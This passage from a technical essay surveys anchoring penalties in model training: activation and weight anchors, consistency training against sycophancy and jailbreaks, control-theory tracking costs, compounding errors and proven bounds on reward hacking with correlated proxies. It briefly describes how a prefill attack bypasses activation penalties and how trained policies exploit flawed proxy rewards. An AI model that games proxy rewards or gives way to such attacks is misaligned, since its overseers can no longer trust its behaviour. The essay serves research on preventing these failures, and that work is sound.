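Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, argued that distance between weights is a poor guide to what a network has retained, and that distance between activations is a better one. Their penalty, LDIFS (for "ℓ2 distance in feature space"), is

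λ · (1/N) · Σ ‖Φ_θ(x_n) − Φ_θ0(x_n)‖², summed over N training inputs

where Φ(x) joins together the activation vectors from five points in the network, each scaled to length 1. Using every layer would have taken too much memory.

They tested LDIFS on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. After fine-tuning CLIP on one image task, they measured how well a linear classifier could perform eight other tasks using the model's activations. The table gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task and, in brackets, the average change on the other eight, in percentage points.

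| Fine-tuned on | No anchor | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite images | 98.9% (−3.8) | 98.2% (−0.9) | 98.2% (+1.3) |
| traffic signs | 98.5% (−0.9) | 95.0% (+1.2) | 97.8% (+1.3) |
| house numbers | 97.5% (−8.7) | 96.5% (−2.1) | 97.0% (−0.3) |

On traffic signs, the two anchors preserved the other skills about equally, but L2-SP lowered the score on the new task by 3.5 points and LDIFS by only 0.7. The models trained with LDIFS ended up further from their starting weights than those trained with L2-SP, but closer to their starting activations. Their weights had changed in ways that helped with the new task but changed the measured activations little.

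In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the natural place to measure activations is the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) applied LDIFS to the residual stream at every fifth layer and all token positions. The penalty did almost nothing to stop narrow fine-tuning from causing bad behaviour on unrelated topics.

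### Matching an altered prompt to a clean one

An activation anchor can also teach a model to change. Language models often agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests, which is called *sycophancy*, or comply with a dangerous request when someone dresses it up as fiction, which is one kind of *jailbreak*. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to process such a "wrapped" prompt as they would the clean request inside it. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), minimises

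‖h_k,t(wrapped prompt) − h_k,t,ref(clean prompt)‖², averaged over layers k and matching token positions t

where h is the residual stream. The reference is still the original model, but it reads a different prompt. The starting model therefore already incurs a penalty and has to change to reduce it.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues simulated perfectly successful training by copying the clean prompt's activations into the network while it processed the wrapped prompt. With activations replaced at every layer and prompt position, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing them at a single layer gave 65%. Training to match all positions was unstable, so ACT is limited to the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. The trained model avoided sycophancy only 64% of the time.

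Unlike ACT, output training teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the text it wrote for the clean one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, jailbreaks still succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT but only 5.7% after output training. However, the ACT model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, while the output-trained model answered 75.5%.

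Both methods copy whatever the model does with the clean prompt, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the clean response was already safe. Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that this kind of training can reinforce a model's existing bad behaviour.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and to activations inside the *MLP* blocks, which process each token separately. Averaged over five models, matching attention patterns cut how often suggested answers swayed the model to 1.9% of its original level, and matching MLP activations cut it to 19%. Both methods did better than output training.

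These methods seem to work through much the same internal change as ACT. Gautam and colleagues took prompts where the original model followed a wrong suggestion and the trained model did not. Copying one mid-layer residual vector from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement.

Their tests of distance measures on MLP activations are harder to interpret. A penalty based on the cosine of the angle between two vectors reduced sycophancy by 87%, while one based on the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1 reduced it by only 33%. These penalties compare the same thing, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is exactly 2 minus twice the cosine. The cosine also discards the vectors' lengths, so the gap isn't explained by their claim that scaling loses that information. It more likely comes from the penalties' effective strengths or another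 detail of training.

### What closeness implies about outputs

The distance between two sets of weights can be a poor measure of how much their outputs differ, even in a single hidden unit. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by b. With a = b = 1, it passes on any positive input unchanged. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, its output is the same for every input, although the squared distance between the two settings is about 81.8. Raising both weights from 1 to 1.5 moves them a squared distance of only 0.5 but multiplies the output by 2.25.

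Fisher weighting corrects part of this. Raising a by 10% has the same effect on the output in both settings, but the plain squared distance is 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. The Fisher information for a is proportional to b², which is 1 in the first setting and 0.01 in the second, so the weighted distance is 0.01 in both. The correction is only local, though. A Fisher penalty measured at a = b = 1 is still large for the move to a = 10 and b = 0.1, even though that move leaves the output unchanged.

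Activations are closer to the outputs than weights are. If the final layer and the vector entering it are both unchanged for a given input, the output is unchanged too. A match at an earlier layer doesn't guarantee the same output by itself, because the later layers may have changed.

When the trained model's activations only approximately match the reference's, the direction of the mismatch matters as well as its size. The final layer scores each possible token by multiplying the activation vector by that token's scoring vector. (Most language models also rescale the activations just before this step, which this example ignores.) Suppose two tokens are equally likely and their scoring vectors differ by a vector of length 2. Shifting the activations by 2 along that vector changes the gap between the scores by 4, which moves the odds from even to about 98 to 2. Shifting them by 50 at right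 angles to it does not change the two tokens' relative odds. The squared penalty is 4 for the first shift and 2,500 for the second.

Similar outputs can also come from quite different activations. Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B both by training on outputs and by training on activations (ACT). Training on outputs moved the model's answers to wrapped prompts towards its clean answers, but moved its activations on the two kinds of prompt further apart. ACT brought the activations together but barely increased the probability of the exact clean answers.

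A *Lipschitz bound* can turn closeness in weights or activations into a guarantee about outputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. In the final layer, if no token's scoring vector is longer than R, an activation change of length d moves every score by at most Rd. Each log-probability then moves by at most 2Rd, so the KL divergence at that position is at most 2Rd nats. With R = 1 and d = 0.01, this gives a useful limit of 0.02 nats. With d = 2, the limit is 4 nats, which allows a token's probability to change by a factor of about 55.

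For a change further from the output, the standard bound multiplies the constants of all the later layers and quickly becomes too loose to help. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, yet together they return every vector unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million times too large. Bounds that start from a change in weights are usually looser still, because they also depend on the size of the inputs to the changed layer.

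### Inputs, layers and positions outside the penalty

An activation anchor directly constrains the model only on the inputs, layers and token positions where training measures it. Activations can also stay close to the reference on other inputs, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS to satellite images alone, the activations also stayed close on traffic signs and everyday objects. Anchoring only the last layer preserved the model's other skills much less well.

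Even on measured inputs, the penalty is an average. An average squared distance of 0.01 could mean a distance of 0.1 on every input, or a distance of 10 on one input in 10,000 and perfect agreement on the rest.

The clearest failure of activation penalties comes from the token positions where they are measured. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer, such as a promise to help, and the model continues from there. Activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without the prefill. Gautam and colleagues measured all three activation penalties on the prompt and found that this gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Output training, which acts on the positions after the prompt, eliminated the attack's effect. It also nearly eliminated the frustration that one model expressed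 when users kept rejecting its answers over 20 turns, while all three activation methods made that frustration worse.

### Memory and computation

| Anchor | Extra storage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| starting weights | one number per weight | very little |
| Fisher-weighted weights | two numbers per weight | one estimate of F on old data, then very little |
| activations | the reference model and the chosen activations | a forward pass through the reference for each batch |
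| output probabilities | the reference model | a forward pass through the reference for each batch |

For a model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, storing one more number per weight takes another 14 gigabytes. L2-SP added less than 1% to the arithmetic of each training step in Li and colleagues' tests. EWC needs data from the old task, which developers fine-tuning a model may not have. In van de Ven's comparison, calculating the Fisher exactly lengthened training from 627 to 972 seconds, but using only 500 old examples reduced the total to 668 seconds.

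The storage for activations grows with the length of the text. For a model with 30 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, one 1,000-token text produces about 246 megabytes of residual activations at two bytes per number. Keeping only every fifth layer reduces this to 49 megabytes. An extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the computation of a training step, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Kaczér and colleagues nevertheless considered the overhead of both LDIFS and a KL penalty negligible.

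Many developers now fine-tune only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights frozen. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so activation anchors and KL penalties don't need a second copy of the model. A plain weight anchor doesn't need one either, because the adapter contains the whole change to the weights.

ACT also takes two forward passes per step, one for each prompt, and its strength has to be set carefully. Africa and Mani reported activation values of 100 to 300 or more, so they multiplied the squared distance by 0.0001. Irpan and colleagues used the same factor and found that even small gradients from activations could change behaviour a lot. They expect output training to be easier to use in production because it doesn't need access to the model's internal activations.

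## What does a squared penalty on a system's state guarantee about its path?

When the reference is a target state, the standard objective in control engineering is a *quadratic tracking cost*, which adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort:

cost = Σ ( q · x_t² + r · u_t² ), summed over the time steps t

Here x_t is the deviation from the target, u_t is the control action, and q and r are weights. A learned controller can use the negative of this cost as its reward.

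Measuring the sum of squared deviations puts a limit on the path. If the sum for one trajectory is 1, no single deviation was larger than 1. If the sum averages 1 over many trajectories, at most 1% of them can ever stray by 10 or more, because each of those has a sum of at least 100. These limits apply only under the conditions of the measurement. The sum after training can't be predicted from q alone, because it also depends on what pushes against the controller.

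### Why the system settles off target

Suppose that each extra degree in a room costs g in fuel per hour, and that a heating policy minimizes this cost plus a penalty of ½λ times the squared shortfall from 20 degrees. The best steady temperature is then g/λ degrees below the target, the same balance point as for a weight under a constant reward slope. With g = 0.5, the room settles at 19.5 degrees for λ = 1 and at 19.95 for λ = 10, and no finite λ brings it to 20.

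A *homeostatic* agent, which receives reward for keeping internal variables near set points, makes this trade-off for several variables at once. For example, a robot without enough time to fully recharge and cool down might have to split a total shortfall of 10 units between the two. Putting the whole shortfall on one variable gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while an even split gives 5² + 5² = 50. The squared penalty therefore discourages the robot from neglecting either variable, but leaves both off target.

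An error can also remain when holding the target costs nothing extra. The pull of a squared penalty is proportional to the deviation, as in *proportional control*, where the correction is a fixed gain K times the current error. Let a steady wind push a drone 0.1 metres off course at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K · x(t) + 0.1

The drone comes to rest where the correction equals the wind, at x = 0.1/K. A gain of K = 0.2 leaves it 0.5 metres off course, and K = 1 leaves it 0.1 metres off. At K = 1.9 the resting error is 0.053 metres, but the drone overshoots at every step and settles slowly. At K = 2 or above it never settles, so no stable gain brings the resting error below 0.05 metres. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves the general version of this limit for a controller that steers a language model's activations.

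This matters for tracking costs because the controller that minimizes such a cost for a linear system, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), is itself proportional feedback. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses that the LQR is optimal only for the specified model. A steady push that the model omits leaves the system off target.

Learned controllers have a further source of error. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (Wang, Zheng and Lin, 2024) isolates it in a simulated car that had to keep a set gap behind another. The controller that exactly minimised the quadratic cost left an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The learned controller settled 0.27 metres off, although its total cost was only about 1% higher (9.24 against 9.12).

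The shape of the penalty explains much of this. In their formula, the squared penalty for an error of 0.27 metres is about 0.0001 per step, which gives training very little signal for reducing the error. A penalty on the absolute error is 0.006 for the same error. Using it cut the steady error to 0.003 metres but made the car's acceleration change abruptly.

### Adding up past errors

If the drone is exactly on target, proportional control applies no correction, so the wind blows it off again. The usual remedy is an *integral term*, a correction based on the running total of past errors. The total keeps growing while any error remains, so the drone can come to rest only where the error is zero and the integral term alone cancels the wind.

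*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) proves that, in a stable loop, an integral term cancels the part of a disturbance that the control signal can act on. It cannot remove the rest, just as a drone without sideways thrust cannot cancel a crosswind, however long its controller accumulates the error.

Designers of learned controllers have added the running total in different places:

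- Wang and colleagues put it in the reward, which reduced the car's error from 0.27 metres to less than 0.01.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) treats it as an extra part of the system's state, so that the quadratic cost penalises it too.
- Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, had the policy produce two numbers for each actuator, one to apply immediately and one to add to a running total. This cut the steady error by up to 52% on two electrical control tasks.

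A nuclear fusion experiment shows how much an integral term can matter when the model is slightly wrong. In a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, any vertical displacement of a tall plasma grows unless a controller corrects it. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, designed controllers using data from one plasma discharge and tested them in a simulation of another. The LQR controller never kept the plasma within 5 millimetres of its target for the required 20 milliseconds. Adding the integral term made the plasma settle in 79 milliseconds and cut the time-weighted error by about 90% at almost the same voltage. The term also reduced the learned controller's error by 78%. On the real machine, the learned controller held the plasma steady in more than ten discharges, with average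 errors typically between 1 and 5 millimetres.

Integral action learned in simulation does not always carry over to real hardware. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a drone controller had learned to remove steady errors in the simulator but still had one in real flight. Several integrator designs reduced the error without eliminating it. Estimating the error and shifting the target by that amount worked.

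### The same problem in the training loop

Penalties on crossing a limit behave similarly during training. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) treats training as a feedback loop in which the error is the shortfall from a required probability of staying safe. A squared penalty weights safety in each update in proportion to this shortfall. The *Lagrangian method* instead weights it by the running total of these shortfalls.

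Suppose safety needs a weight of 2 to balance the reward, and the target is a 99.9% chance of a safe trajectory. A penalty with gain 100 reaches a weight of 2 only when the shortfall is 0.02, so training settles at 97.9%. A gain of 1,000 gives 99.7%, but large gains make training oscillate. The running total can reach 2 and stay there after the shortfall is gone.

The Lagrangian method can also overshoot. If early policies are very unsafe, the total grows too large and makes the policy too cautious. Even a perfectly safe policy exceeds the target by only 0.001, so lowering the total by 1 takes about 1,000 updates. Peng and colleagues combine both kinds of feedback and stop or slow the accumulation while the shortfall is large. They tested this in a car-following simulation and on a real robot avoiding a moving obstacle. Even when the method works perfectly, it controls the probability of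 an unsafe trajectory, so one trajectory in a thousand may still cross the limit.

Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) note in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* that the best achievable cost approaches the best cost under a hard limit as the penalty grows, but that any finite penalty still lets the state go past the limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, put a squared penalty on violating limits on how often a policy visits each state and action. They guarantee that the average violation is small, but not that it is zero.

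One practical response is to penalise violations of stricter limits than the real ones. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) did this for a bioreactor in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, choosing the margin between the two sets of limits so that simulated trajectories stayed within the real ones with the required probability.

### Small action errors in stable and unstable systems

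Some penalties act on a controller's actions and leave the state out. Whether small action errors keep the path close to the reference then depends on the system. Take

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + u(t)

and let the action differ from the reference action by 0.01 at every step. The state error e starts at zero and follows e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.01, so after t steps it is 0.01 · (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

| a | State error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
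|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | grows exponentially |

The squared action errors over 50 steps add up to 0.005 in every row, so an action penalty is the same in all of them. The final state error also depends on when the action errors occur. A single action error of 0.071 has the same square as the 50 small errors' squares added together. With a = 1.1, it leaves a final state error of about 7.5 if it occurs at the first step, but only 0.071 if it occurs at the last.

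*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of the stable case. A system is *exponentially incrementally stable* if, after k further steps, the effect of any past difference in action is at most C · ρᵏ times the size of that difference, for some constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1. If two paths start together and their actions never differ by more than ε, their states never differ by more than Cε/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, as in the table.

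That guarantee holds only if the action errors stay small on the path the learned controller actually follows. Suppose a = 0.9 and the reference path stays at x = 0 with no action. A learned policy that outputs u = 0.2x matches the reference perfectly on that path. But once anything disturbs the state, the error grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, so the policy has made a stable system unstable.

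Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this kind of failure can be unavoidable when a policy is learned from demonstrations. They constructed pairs of stable systems that cannot be told apart using the demonstrations, where the correct policy for one destabilises the other. Any smooth, deterministic policy learned from these demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with task length on at least one of the two systems. Executing several planned actions before observing the state again can avoid the problem, but if the system may be unstable without control, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid it.

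### Requiring progress at every step

Engineers who want a guarantee about the whole path often look for a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number V. This number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. If V meets these conditions throughout a region around the target, every path that starts close enough converges to the target.

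For x(t+1) = 0.9 · x(t), the function V = x² meets the condition because each step multiplies V by 0.81. If the multiplier on x is 1.1 and there is no control, each step multiplies V by 1.21 and the condition fails. Adding the feedback u = −0.3x lowers the multiplier on x from 1.1 to 0.8, so V falls by 36% per step.

A required rate of decrease gives a limit for every time step. If V falls by at least 10% each time, it is below 0.6% of its starting value after 50 steps. A penalty can encourage the same decrease:

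λ · average of max( 0, V(x_t+1) − 0.9 · V(x_t) )

The penalty is zero wherever V falls fast enough, but a policy can still violate this condition if doing so brings enough reward. The penalty is also averaged only over states sampled in training, while a proof of stability needs the decrease to hold throughout a stated region, as *Physical AI* points out. *Physical AI* also distinguishes stability from safety, since a stable robot may hit an obstacle on its way to the target.

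With limited motor power, the required decrease may be impossible. For this situation, Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, designed a penalty for soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates future reward. They tested it on simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors). From 24 recorded episodes, they fitted a linear model of the tracking error and derived a quadratic function W from it. At each state, the penalty pushes the policy to shrink W at a set rate or, where that is impossible, to bring W close to the lowest value that any allowed action can reach according to the model.

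A running total of violations sets the penalty's strength during training. The total also shrinks by a small fraction at each update, so once the strength settles, it is proportional to the remaining violation. The penalty therefore discourages violations without imposing a hard limit.

The table compares this with two other uses of the same model. Residual SAC adds a learned correction to a fixed controller. The "action prior" is an anchoring penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and that controller's action. Each entry gives the average score out of 250 and, in brackets, the share of test episodes in which the drone left the allowed region.

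| Task and control range | Plain SAC | Residual SAC | Action prior | Lyapunov penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, doubled | 169 (4%) | 130 (45%) | 129 (46%) | 195 (10%) |
| 2D, normal | 132 (19%) | 172 (12%) | 176 (12%) | 186 (8%) |
| 2D, halved | 106 (82%) | 145 (8%) | 127 (18%) | 148 (1%) |
| 3D, doubled | 87 (43%) | 196 (0%) | 196 (0%) | 189 (3%) |
| 3D, normal | 82 (56%) | 192 (0%) | 195 (0%) | 189 (0%) |
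| 3D, 35% of normal | 76 (88%) | 143 (31%) | 112 (54%) | 150 (20%) |

The Lyapunov penalty beat plain SAC in every row and didn't need retuning when the control range changed. Its advantage over residual SAC was significant only for the normal and doubled ranges in 2D. Retuning the action prior raised its score from 129 to 188 for the doubled 2D range, but didn't help for the smallest 3D range. All the policies trained for only 24,000 steps, and plain SAC was still improving at the end.

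Making the target attainable mattered most in 2D. When the target required a fixed rate of decrease, more than half of the states visited after the early phase of training had no allowed action that could meet it. The penalty strength climbed to about 15, compared with at most 0.14 for the attainable target, and the score at the normal range fell from 186 to 166.

Kushwaha and Biron also froze each trained policy and looked for its worst step in 19 new episodes. On the tracking tasks, all but three of the policies failed the test for a steady decrease in W, whatever the training method. The three that passed shrank W by only 0.1% to 0.2% at their worst step, beyond a small fixed allowance. Kushwaha and Biron state that none of their results guarantees that the controlled system is stable, and they withdraw a claim from earlier versions of the paper that violations fall steadily during training.

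## Does staying close at each step keep the whole trajectory close?

A policy can differ only slightly from its reference at every step and still follow a very different trajectory. A KL penalty on a chatbot compares the model with its reference one token at a time, but a user reads the whole answer. Agents that run commands and controllers that dose insulin make hundreds of choices, and each choice affects the situation they face next.

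### Divergence adds up over the steps

Just as an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, a trajectory's log-ratio is a sum over its actions. The environment's responses add nothing, because their probabilities are the same for the trained policy and the reference and cancel. Averaging over the policy's own trajectories gives the *chain rule*, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves for conversations:

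KL(whole trajectory) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ], summed over the steps t

Here s_t is whatever the policy sees at step t, which for a chatbot is the text so far.

A divergence of 0.01 nats is small, about the difference between giving a token a 50% chance and a 57% chance. But an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer and 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

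The average also doesn't show where the differences are. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. After one training method, which had no KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence. After a more restrictive method, more than 98% did. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the original's tokens into the trained model's answers erased it.

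### How much likelier a rare event can become

Take any event that a trajectory either contains or doesn't, such as revealing a password. Let q be its probability under the reference, p its probability under the trained policy, and K the KL of the whole trajectory. By the chain rule, K equals the KL for whether the event happens plus the average KL for everything else about the trajectory once that is known. The second part can't be negative, so the first can't exceed K. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this step, the *data-processing inequality*, in general form. For a single event it gives

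p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ K

The table solves this for an event that happens once in a million trajectories under the reference.

| Average KL per token, over 1,000 tokens | Total KL (nats) | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 76% |
| 0.0138 | 13.8 | 100% |

A simpler formula, p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/q), gives slightly looser limits of 12% for 1 nat and 77% for 10. Once K reaches ln(1/q), 13.8 nats here, the bound allows any probability. The exact limits can't be improved without knowing more about the policy, because a policy can reach them by making every trajectory containing the event likelier by the same factor and scaling down all the others equally.

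Choosing β doesn't determine K, the divergence that training actually reached. Copying the reference incurs no penalty, so at the optimum the KL can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β. With β = 0.001 and a gain of 1 point, that allows up to 1,000 nats. Bai and colleagues' chatbots typically stayed below 100 nats, but even at 100 nats the bound places no limit on any behavior that the reference shows more than about once in 10⁴³ answers.

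The bound is also an average over the prompts used to measure the KL. An average of 0.01 nats per answer could mean 10 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The one-in-a-million event could then have a 76% probability on that prompt, although its average probability over all prompts would be below 0.08%.

### How small changes compound

A single unusual action can put a policy in a state that the reference rarely visits. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a robot that learned from demonstrations then has to act on observations unlike those in its training data, which leads to further errors. Roboticists call this *compounding*.

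Suppose a policy copies its reference except for a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If it always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course in a 100-step task and 0.2 steps in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. The growth is roughly squared because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, as in the chain rule, and also makes each mistake last longer. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared growth to the learner's inability to get back on track.

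That growth is a worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that plain imitation solved the benchmarks then in common use, so those benchmarks were poor tests of compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of states prevent errors from compounding, even in unstable systems.

The standard remedy in imitation learning is to collect correct actions for the states the learned policy reaches and retrain on them. A reverse KL penalty in reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, because it is computed on the policy's own trajectories. But it can only pull the policy towards what the reference would do in those states, and the reference may also be bad at recovering from mistakes.

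Reinforcement learning can directly improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model with a version trained on multi-step tasks, in the same situations. The trained model chose the better next action in 46.8% of situations on a coding task and 42.8% on a navigation game. After the experimenters inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From these positions, the trained model finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original model. So a model can do much better over a whole task without doing better at a typical step.

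### Measuring where a policy spends its time

Comparing actions misses changes in where a policy ends up. The *occupancy measure* records this directly, as the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

The term in braces is 1 when the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ_π(s, a) add up to 1. Before this scaling, the weights for γ = 0.99 add up to 100, the same as for 100 undiscounted steps. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ_π(s, a) times the reward for each pair, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under any reward function on states and actions.

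Suppose that a policy starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one from which it never returns. The reference slips with a 1% chance per step and the trained policy with a 2% chance, so the KL between their actions in the good state is about 0.004 nats per step. They behave identically in the bad state, so the KL there is zero. With γ = 0.99, the reference spends 50% of its discounted time in the bad state and the trained policy 66%. The KL between their occupancy measures is 0.058 nats, about 40 times the average per-step KL of 0.0013. The time the trained policy spends in the bad state pulls the per-step average down, because the KL there is zero.

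### A guarantee when the proxy correlates with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Designers choose a proxy that seems to track the real goal for ordinary behaviour, so the paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

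Their Theorem 5.1 states that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ) ]

Each gain is the trained policy's average reward minus the reference's. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of that reward under the reference, puts the two rewards on a common scale. The last term contains the *chi-squared divergence* between the occupancy measures:

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)²/μ_ref, summed over all states and actions

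The divergence grows very large when the policy often visits states and actions that the reference rarely visits. It is infinite if the policy visits a state and action that the reference never visits, so the theorem requires that this never happens. The factor 1 − r² shrinks the deduction as the correlation r improves, and the deduction is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy.

The proof splits the proxy, on the common scale, into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference's occupancy measure to the policy's can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

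Suppose r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25. The deduction is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.3, so the true reward has risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If r is 0.5 instead, the deduction is 0.43, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the bound no longer rules out a loss.

By the same inequality, the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², which is 0.5 in the example. The bound is positive only if the gain exceeds √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 60% for r = 0.8, 87% for r = 0.5 and 99.5% for r = 0.1. So with a weak proxy, almost all of the policy's movement away from the reference has to go into raising the proxy.

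Removing the constants turns the bound into a training objective:

maximise (average proxy reward) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

Copying the reference makes the bound zero, so a policy that fully maximises this objective can't earn less true reward than the reference, though it might not earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where a policy could improve both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. Developers also don't know r, because they can't measure the true reward.

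Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the bound by working out the worst true reward that a given correlation allows. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. Both bounds are positive in the same cases, so the sharper one guarantees a larger gain but doesn't extend the guarantee to weaker proxies.

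### Why the average per-step divergence is not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that penalising the average per-step divergence gives no such guarantee. Their result holds for KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same broad family, and for any penalty that is a fixed, strictly increasing function of the average. For each such penalty, they construct a task where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference.

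The construction has four states. In two of them the proxy and the true reward agree, which produces the correlation. Of the other two, one has a true reward of +1 and a proxy reward of −1, and the other has the reverse. As in the earlier example, the trained policy doubles a small chance of moving from the state with true reward +1 to the one with true reward −1.

With r = 0.5, γ = 0.99, and slip chances of 1% and 2%, this raises the average proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The average per-step KL is 0.0003 nats, so β would have to exceed about 250 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. If the slip chances are ten times smaller and γ is 0.999, the rewards change by almost the same amounts, but β has to exceed about 2,500. For any fixed β, the change still increases the penalized reward if the task is long enough.

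This is consistent with the chain rule, which concerns the sum of the divergences. The discounted sum is about 0.03 nats in both versions of the task, and a β of about 2.6 on that sum would be enough for either. In general, the KL between occupancy measures can't exceed the discounted sum of per-step KLs, because picking one step at random from a trajectory discards information about the other steps. But training on a control task normally sums the reward over the steps too. Summing both gives the same balance between reward and penalty as averaging both, so the problem remains.

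### Tests on traffic, lockdowns, insulin and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on four simulated control tasks with flawed proxies:

- In traffic control, the policy drives some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. The reference imitates a standard model of human driving.
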